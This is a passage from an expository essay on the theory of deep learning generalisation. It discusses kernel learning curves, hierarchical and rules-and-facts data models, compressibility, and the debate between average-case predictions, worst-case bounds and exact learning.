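κ solves the equation κ = λ + Σ κηᵢ/(κ + nηᵢ), where λ is the ridge penalty, n is the number of examples and ηᵢ is the eigenvalue of pattern i. Kernel regression learns a pattern once nηᵢ is well above κ. For example, with κ = 1 and 1,000 examples, the average predictor has learned 99% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.1, but only 9% of one with eigenvalue 0.0001. A target made mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues can therefore be learned from few examples. Canatar and colleagues call this property task-model alignment.

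Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST digits with a neural tangent kernel. Telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s, as the formula predicted. The two tasks had very similar eigenvalues, but the first few patterns accounted for more of the target in the easier one. The predictions also matched the measured errors for another kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Again the eigenvalues were similar, but the alignment was very different. When they added noise to the labels, the error rose to a peak and then fell as the sample grew, which the formula also predicted.

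These are typical errors, derived with the replica method, and they are far more accurate than any worst-case bound for the same problems. However, the calculation requires the eigenfunctions on the whole data set and all the correct labels, so it explains a learning curve using facts about the distribution that a learner with a small sample doesn't have. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) reduces this requirement by approximating the eigenfunctions with standard polynomials that depend only on the covariances of the inputs. The target still has to be expressed in terms of these polynomials.

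When theorists have no real data to measure, they usually assume that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Learning patterns of degree k in d dimensions then takes on the order of d^k examples. MNIST images have 784 pixels and so about 300,000 quadratic patterns, five times the number of training images. Each degree can have its own peak in the learning curve, and the patterns not yet learned act as additional noise. *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (2024) notes that real data are rarely so symmetric, and uses the symmetric case only to bound what a kernel can learn on other data. These bounds correlated well with results on real data sets.

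The formula's main omission is that an ordinary neural network can learn new features during training, whereas a kernel's patterns are fixed beforehand. Canatar and colleagues found that a network with 50,000 hidden units followed the predicted curve on synthetic data until the sample was large enough for the network's finite width to matter.

### Parts within parts

The random hierarchy model of Cagnetta and colleagues imitates the way letters form words and words form phrases. A class label expands into a short string of high-level features, each of these expands into a string of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. At every step, a feature has m interchangeable expansions, which act as synonyms.

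With L levels and m synonyms, a deep convolutional network needs about m^L examples per class. For ten classes, eight synonyms, three levels and strings of length two, that is about 5,000 examples out of 21 million possible inputs. Synonyms have the same statistical relationship with the class, and at about that sample size the network can detect this relationship and treat synonyms alike, one level at a time. Shallow networks need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the input. The data model leaves out ambiguity, since each string has only one possible meaning, and all its trees have the same shape.

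No exact learning curve is known for the random hierarchy model. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) therefore studies a simpler tree. The root's label is +1 or −1, and every node passes its value to two children, each of which flips it with probability ε. After ℓ generations, the N = 2^ℓ leaves form the input, from which a linear classifier has to recover the root's label.

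Taking a majority vote of the leaves is close to the best possible method, and it works on very deep trees if ε is below about 0.146. The learner has to discover from examples that all leaves deserve equal weight. For ε between about 0.080 and 0.146, the number of examples this takes grows like

N^ω, where ω = 1 − 2·log₂(r) and r = 2(1 − 2ε)²

With ε = 0.12 and 65,536 leaves, the full formula gives a sample size of about 1,300. A linear classifier with one weight per leaf has a VC dimension of 65,536, so a distribution-free guarantee would need far more examples. For ε below 0.080, a single example allows better predictions than chance, however deep the tree.

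If regularisation is weak, the error rises again when the number of examples is comparable to N, because the classifier starts to fit noise. It then falls a second time. The first fall depends only on the statistics of the data. Simulations with up to 65,536 leaves closely followed the predicted curves.

The tree also shows that covariances alone can give a misleading error estimate. If exactly one of the root's two children flips, the two halves of the tree support opposite answers and the majority vote is right only half the time. The vote's overall error is therefore at least ε. For ε = 0.02, a Gaussian model with the same mean and variance as the vote gives an error of about 0.05%, but the true error is at least 2%. Garnier-Brun and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the exact distribution of the vote and treating only the other directions as Gaussian.

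Their model is much simpler than language or images. It has two symbols, a fixed tree, and a single flip rate. A linear classifier does nearly as well as possible on its data, so the model can't explain why deep networks do better than shallow ones on real data.

### Rules and exceptions

Real data also contain facts that don't follow from any rule. English speakers can apply a rule to get "jumped" from "jump", but have to memorise "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) combines the teacher-student perceptron with random labels. A teacher labels a fraction 1 − ε of the training examples, and the rest are facts, labelled by coin toss. The learner isn't told which examples are facts. It has to reproduce the facts exactly and apply the teacher's rule to new inputs.

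To the learner, the facts look just like label noise, but here memorising them is part of the task. A linear classifier can't do both well, because the teacher's weights get half of the facts wrong. A kernel can, because in high dimensions it splits into a linear part of strength μ₁², which learns the rule, and a non-linear remainder of strength μ⋆², which stores the exceptions. As in benign overfitting, the remainder acts like a ridge penalty. For regression with squared error, the best total penalty satisfies

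λ + μ⋆² = μ₁²·( π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1 )

Perfect memorisation requires λ to be practically zero, so the non-linear part must supply the whole penalty. Its strength should be 0.94 times that of the linear part with 10% facts, and 5.3 times with 50% facts. The ratio is only about 0.36 for the kernel of a very wide ReLU network in which only the last layer is trained. This network therefore needs an extra penalty to generalise best, and with that penalty it no longer memorises all the facts.

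With 10% facts and 2.2 examples per dimension, a kernel with the right balance memorises everything and has an error of 20.8% on the rule, compared with the lowest possible error of 20.1%. But as the number of examples n grows, this kernel's error falls only as 1/√n, while the best possible method's error falls as 1/n. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can achieve the faster rate and also memorise the facts.

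In this model the inputs are Gaussian, the rule is linear and the facts are unrelated to each other. To test it on more realistic data, Farné and colleagues trained kernels on photographs from CIFAR-10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were photographs of cars with random labels. The kernel width that generalised best when the kernel also had to memorise the cars differed from the width that generalised best when the penalty could be chosen freely, so memorising and generalising still conflicted. The conflict was much weaker in deeper networks that learned their own features, but the theory doesn't cover those networks.

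### Compressible data

Each of these models assumes a particular kind of structure. Goldblum and colleagues argue more generally that real data sets are highly compressible. Very few of the labellings in the no-free-lunch theorem can be compressed much, because at most one in 2^k has a description k bits shorter than the plain list of labels.

The PAC-Bayes experiment of Dziugaite and Roy shows roughly how unusual real labels are. Listing whether each of their 55,000 MNIST digits was below 5 takes 55,000 bits. Describing their smaller noisy network takes about 7,400 bits, and correcting the 2.8% of training digits it mislabels takes about 10,100 more. Given the images, the labels can therefore be compressed to about a third of their length. Fewer than one in 2^37,000 possible labellings can be compressed this much.

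Goldblum and colleagues also found that convolutional networks, though designed for images, can compress the labels of unrelated data sets, including tabular data. This is part of their evidence for the shared bias towards simplicity that Wilson cites. Such a bias would explain why the description-length bounds can be small for real data, without a separate model of each kind of data.

However, feasible methods can't always learn compressible labels. A program of a few kilobytes can label inputs using a standard cipher and a secret key. Anyone with the key can compress the labels heavily, but they look random to everyone else. Real data must therefore have both a short description and regularities that training can find, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how hard those regularities are to find.

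## Should a theory aim at typical performance or at the worst case?

Canatar and colleagues' formula predicts learning curves for MNIST digits far more accurately than any worst-case bound, but it guarantees nothing about other data. Many theorists would accept that exchange. They think that a theory of deep learning should calculate typical error or attained error, which is the error of the classifier that a given training procedure actually outputs. Their argument has four premises:

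1. A practitioner runs one training procedure on one kind of data.
2. The value of a worst-case bound depends on data distributions or classifiers that do not arise there.
3. That value is therefore a poor guide to the practitioner's actual error.
4. Average-case theories can predict the actual error.

### Does the worst case arise?

The second premise is mostly right for deep networks, because a VC bound has to cover contrived networks, such as those that store labels in the digits of their weights. But it failed on Cohn and Tesauro's two real-valued tasks, where the average error stayed within a constant factor of a worst-case bound. The premise also fails for PAC-Bayes bounds, which change with the classifier that training produces.

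The third premise holds only for large bounds. A small bound is a good guide to the true error, because the error probably lies below it. The success of deep networks doesn't contradict a large bound, since the true error could be either low or high.

Sterkenburg and colleagues, drawing on work by Belkin, argue that bounds on the generalisation gap must be vacuous for classifiers that interpolate noisy labels. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best classifier has a true error of q. An interpolating classifier makes no training errors, so its gap is at least q, however much data there is. Their conclusion is too strong, because if q is 10%, a bound of 11% would show that the classifier is within one percentage point of the best possible. Koehler and colleagues proved a bound of about this quality for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

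### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues make the fullest case for the fourth premise in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They describe an emerging theory of how networks change during training, which they call learning mechanics and which tries to predict aggregate quantities such as the loss. They say such work, like physics, emphasises "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds".

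One of their main examples is the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step. Large models are too expensive to train many times, so engineers would like to find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This fails with standard settings because the best rate falls as networks get wider. A calculation for very wide networks shows how to fix this. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum over N hidden units.

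1. In the standard set-up, the weights in this sum have random signs and a size of about 1/√N. The units' contributions partly cancel, which keeps the output at a moderate size.
2. Training changes the units in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes add up. With 10,000 units, changing each by 1/100 is enough to move the output by 10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1. The wider the network, the less each unit changes, and in the limit the network learns no new features.
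3. If the weights have a size of about 1/N instead, each unit has to change by about 1 to move the output by 1, however wide the network is. Wide networks then still learn features.
4. The maximal update parameterisation extends this reasoning to every layer. It specifies how starting weights and learning rates should scale with width.

Greg Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 on transformers of different widths. Under standard settings the best learning rate fell as width increased, but under the new settings it stayed nearly constant. The prediction could have failed, and engineers can use it. However, it only covers which learning rate gives the lowest loss, not how low that loss will be. The theory also concerns infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully account for how well the method works at practical widths.

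Another successful prediction concerns the curvature of the loss. Near the bottom of a bowl with curvature c, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the training images at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists can now explain much of this behaviour, but Simon and colleagues list its effect on generalisation as an open question.

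Theorists have had less success predicting the test loss of large models. This loss follows power laws in the amount of data, network size and computation, but researchers found these laws by measurement rather than from theory. Ten times as much data cuts the loss by about 21% if the exponent is 0.1, and by about 37% if it is 0.2. Simon and colleagues call predicting the exponents from first principles a decisive test, and no existing theory can do it reliably in realistic settings.

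The theories that predict test error mostly cover kernels and other simple systems, and they need a model of the data. According to Simon and colleagues, kernel approximations often overestimate how many examples a real network needs, because networks learn features suited to the task. The fourth premise is therefore true of some systems and some quantities, but not yet of the error of a large modern network.

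### A complaint about ambition

In the LessWrong discussion of *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, its author complains that learning mechanics has "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". The same author's *Quick Paper Review* of Simon and colleagues' paper explains why, arguing that most of the research explains facts people already knew and that it offers no hope of finding out which algorithm a particular network has learned. It accepts learning-rate transfer as an exception, but notes that engineers could also have derived such rules by experiment or from simple models.

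A few days later, after reading more of the work on wide networks, the author partly withdrew this judgement in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The author now credits that work with cumulative progress and with falsifiable predictions that experiments have confirmed, but still holds that none of this explains why overparameterised networks generalise.

This second assessment seems fair. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of one part of deep learning can be useful without explaining a whole language model, and learning-rate transfer supports their argument. But a theory of how to set the learning rate doesn't replace the generalisation bounds, because it doesn't address how well a trained network will perform on new data.

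One commenter on the review argued that theories of training have become sophisticated but still explain little about the largest models, so the important complexity is probably in the data. The reviewer replied that generalisation also depends on the learner's inductive bias, since a rock learns nothing from any data. Simon and colleagues want a theory that covers both the data and the learner's inductive bias.

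### What an explanation has to supply

Even a theory that predicted a network's error exactly might not explain why the network generalises. Sterkenburg and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation. The classical one is that a method generalises because it chooses from a simple class of classifiers, or because it accepts some training errors to use a simpler class. The newer one, which they find in the work of Belkin, Wilson and others, is that a method chooses from a very large class but picks a simple classifier from those that fit the data.

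Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the word "simple" has changed meaning. In the classical explanation it describes a class of classifiers, and a theorem connects the capacity of the class to the generalisation gap for every data distribution. In the newer explanation it describes a single classifier, for example one with small weights or a short description, though how short a description is depends on the language it is written in. They know of no comparable theorem for single classifiers, so they think that calling a classifier simple is only a disguised way of assuming that such classifiers are good.

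The countable-hypothesis bound guarantees a small generalisation gap for every classifier that can be stored in a short file, whatever the data distribution, so it may seem to be the missing theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that bounds of this type are tight only if the classifiers that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the problem. But they acknowledge that classical theory needs a similar assumption to explain low error, because a small class helps only if it contains a good classifier. The two explanations therefore differ less than this contrast suggests.

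The proof of the bound nevertheless supports their main point. Classifiers with short files get small bounds only because there are few short files. Any equally small collection of classifiers, chosen before seeing the data, could have the same guarantee, however complicated its members were. The bound gives no reason to expect that simple classifiers will fit photographs or text.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible reasons:

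- The world is simple. They find this too sweeping, and point out that the success of machine learning may be evidence for such a claim but can't also be explained by it without further argument.
- People make data simple when they choose what to record and how to classify it. This is plausible for curated collections of images, but less so for text gathered from the internet.
- Data in particular fields have particular regularities. Batterman and Woodward, for instance, argue that deep networks succeed on images because they can exploit the correlations among many pixels and the power laws found in natural scenes.

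The last option is the most promising, although Sterkenburg and colleagues call it something of a retreat because it gives up the generality of the classical theory. Teney and colleagues (2025) found that the bias of standard ReLU networks suits images but not tabular data, so a single preference for simplicity is unlikely to explain every success. The models of structured data in the previous section already provide local explanations of this kind. We still need to connect these explanations to an account of how training produces the bias, and Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to help with this.

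### What average error hides

The first premise, that a practitioner works with one kind of data, often holds during training but fails once the system is in use. György, Lattimore and colleagues point out in *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) that the developers of a general-purpose AI system do not know what people will ask it. Developers test the system on more and more benchmarks and add training data wherever it does badly. György and colleagues take this as a sign that the developers want a system that is right on every input.

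A model with a high average score on one set of questions can do badly on another. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 17 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops. People answered 96.1% of the questions correctly, while the best model answered 10.6% correctly. Another model, which did very well on reasoning and coding tests, scored 3.5%. The exam had only five questions per task, and developers have since released stronger models, but the tested models scored far lower on this exam than on other tests.

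An average can also hide how unreliable a model is when it answers the same question repeatedly. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only an 86% chance of being right five times in a row. Long chains of reasoning make the problem worse. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, a chain of 1,000 independent steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time.

Ordinary testing usually misses rare failures. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 test examples, we can be 95% confident that its true error is below 0.03%. Showing that the error is below one in a million would take about three million examples without a mistake.

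An opponent who chooses the inputs can also make rare failures common. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment with two spheres, the network did well on new points but mislabelled every point in a sample made by moving each training point to the other sphere. Such a sample is extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so it barely affects average error, but someone with the training data could construct it.

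Even a distribution-free bound does not protect against such changes in the data, because it assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

### Right on every input

For tasks with definite right answers, such as arithmetic and logic, György and colleagues recommend exact learning, a goal that Angluin introduced in 1988. Instead of a low average loss, the learner has to achieve a low value of

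max over all inputs x of (expected loss on x)

A classifier's worst-case loss is its maximum expected loss on any single input, where the expectation allows for randomness in the correct label. This maximum equals the largest average loss over all distributions of inputs, with the labelling rule held fixed. If every input has one correct label, the worst-case loss is 0 for a classifier that is always right and 1 for a classifier that makes even one mistake.

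György and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task that Engel and Van den Broeck gave their perceptron, comparing two binary numbers. Two possible rules are "the left number is larger" and "the left number is at least as large", which disagree only when the numbers are equal. For random ten-digit binary numbers this happens once in 1,024 cases, so a learner that picks the wrong rule has an average error of about 0.1%, but an error of 100% if it is tested only on ties.

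No learner can tell the two rules apart until its sample contains a tie. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 2^(m−1) random pairs of m-digit numbers, every learner fails to identify at least one of the rules with probability at least 1/4. This threshold is 512 pairs for ten digits and about 540 million for thirty. Poor coverage doesn't explain the failure, since every possible pair is equally likely to appear in training.

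A learner with the right rule built in would avoid this limit, but ordinary fully connected networks trained by gradient descent do not if their starting weights favour neither label. These networks treat all input positions and both labels alike, and swapping the two numbers and reversing the labels turns one rule into the other. Training on a sample without ties therefore does not favour the correct rule.

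Choosing examples carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. A maximum-margin classifier can learn any linear rule on d binary inputs exactly from at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples. For two ten-digit binary numbers, that is at most 42 examples. But whoever chooses them must already know the rule, and György and colleagues expect that a neural network would do badly with so few.

A network can also be taught the intermediate steps. György and colleagues trained a transformer on logic puzzles with rules such as "if frail then grumpy", and tested it on puzzles generated in two different ways. In earlier work, networks trained only on questions and answers became nearly perfect on one kind of puzzle but did not generalise to the other. When the training examples included the reasoning, accuracy was 100%, to the precision reported, on the kind used in training and 99.9% on the other. This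 is a large improvement on shifted data, but it is still not exact learning.

Exact learning is an unsuitable goal for many other tasks. György and colleagues accept that it is impossible in general where only data define the right answer, as in image recognition. Even where the answer is definite, it may be impractical to check that a network has learned the task exactly. For example, testing every pair of thirty-digit binary numbers would take 2^60, or about 10^18, trials. György and colleagues also consider the objection that current methods may eventually remove all the mistakes that matter in practice. They reply that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable if they could be catastrophic.

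### Matching the target to the purpose

A guarantee for a trained network must cover whatever can still vary. The network is fixed, so a worst case over classifiers is unnecessary. If new inputs will come from the same source as the test set, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds for every data distribution, with little loss of precision. If the source may change, the guarantee must cover the possible changes. If an opponent may choose the inputs, or one error could be disastrous, it must cover every allowed input.

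A separate checker can sometimes provide that certificate. In systems that search for formal proofs, a network suggests steps and the checker accepts only valid ones. The network's average performance determines how quickly the system finds proofs, but their correctness depends only on the checker.

A theory meant for prediction should aim at the error a trained network attains on the data it will be used on. Typical error is a good substitute only when training finds typical classifiers, and in Chen and El Alaoui's simulations training found much better ones. A prediction needs no guarantee for other distributions, but it must be tested on networks and data that were not used to develop the theory.

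An explanation should cover a family of training methods and data sets, and show which of their properties lower the error. Average-case calculations suit this purpose because they let theorists change one property at a time, such as the alignment between a kernel and its target, and see how the error changes. Worst-case results show which assumptions the explanation needs. For example, the no-free-lunch theorem rules out any explanation of low error that would apply equally well to photographs with random labels.
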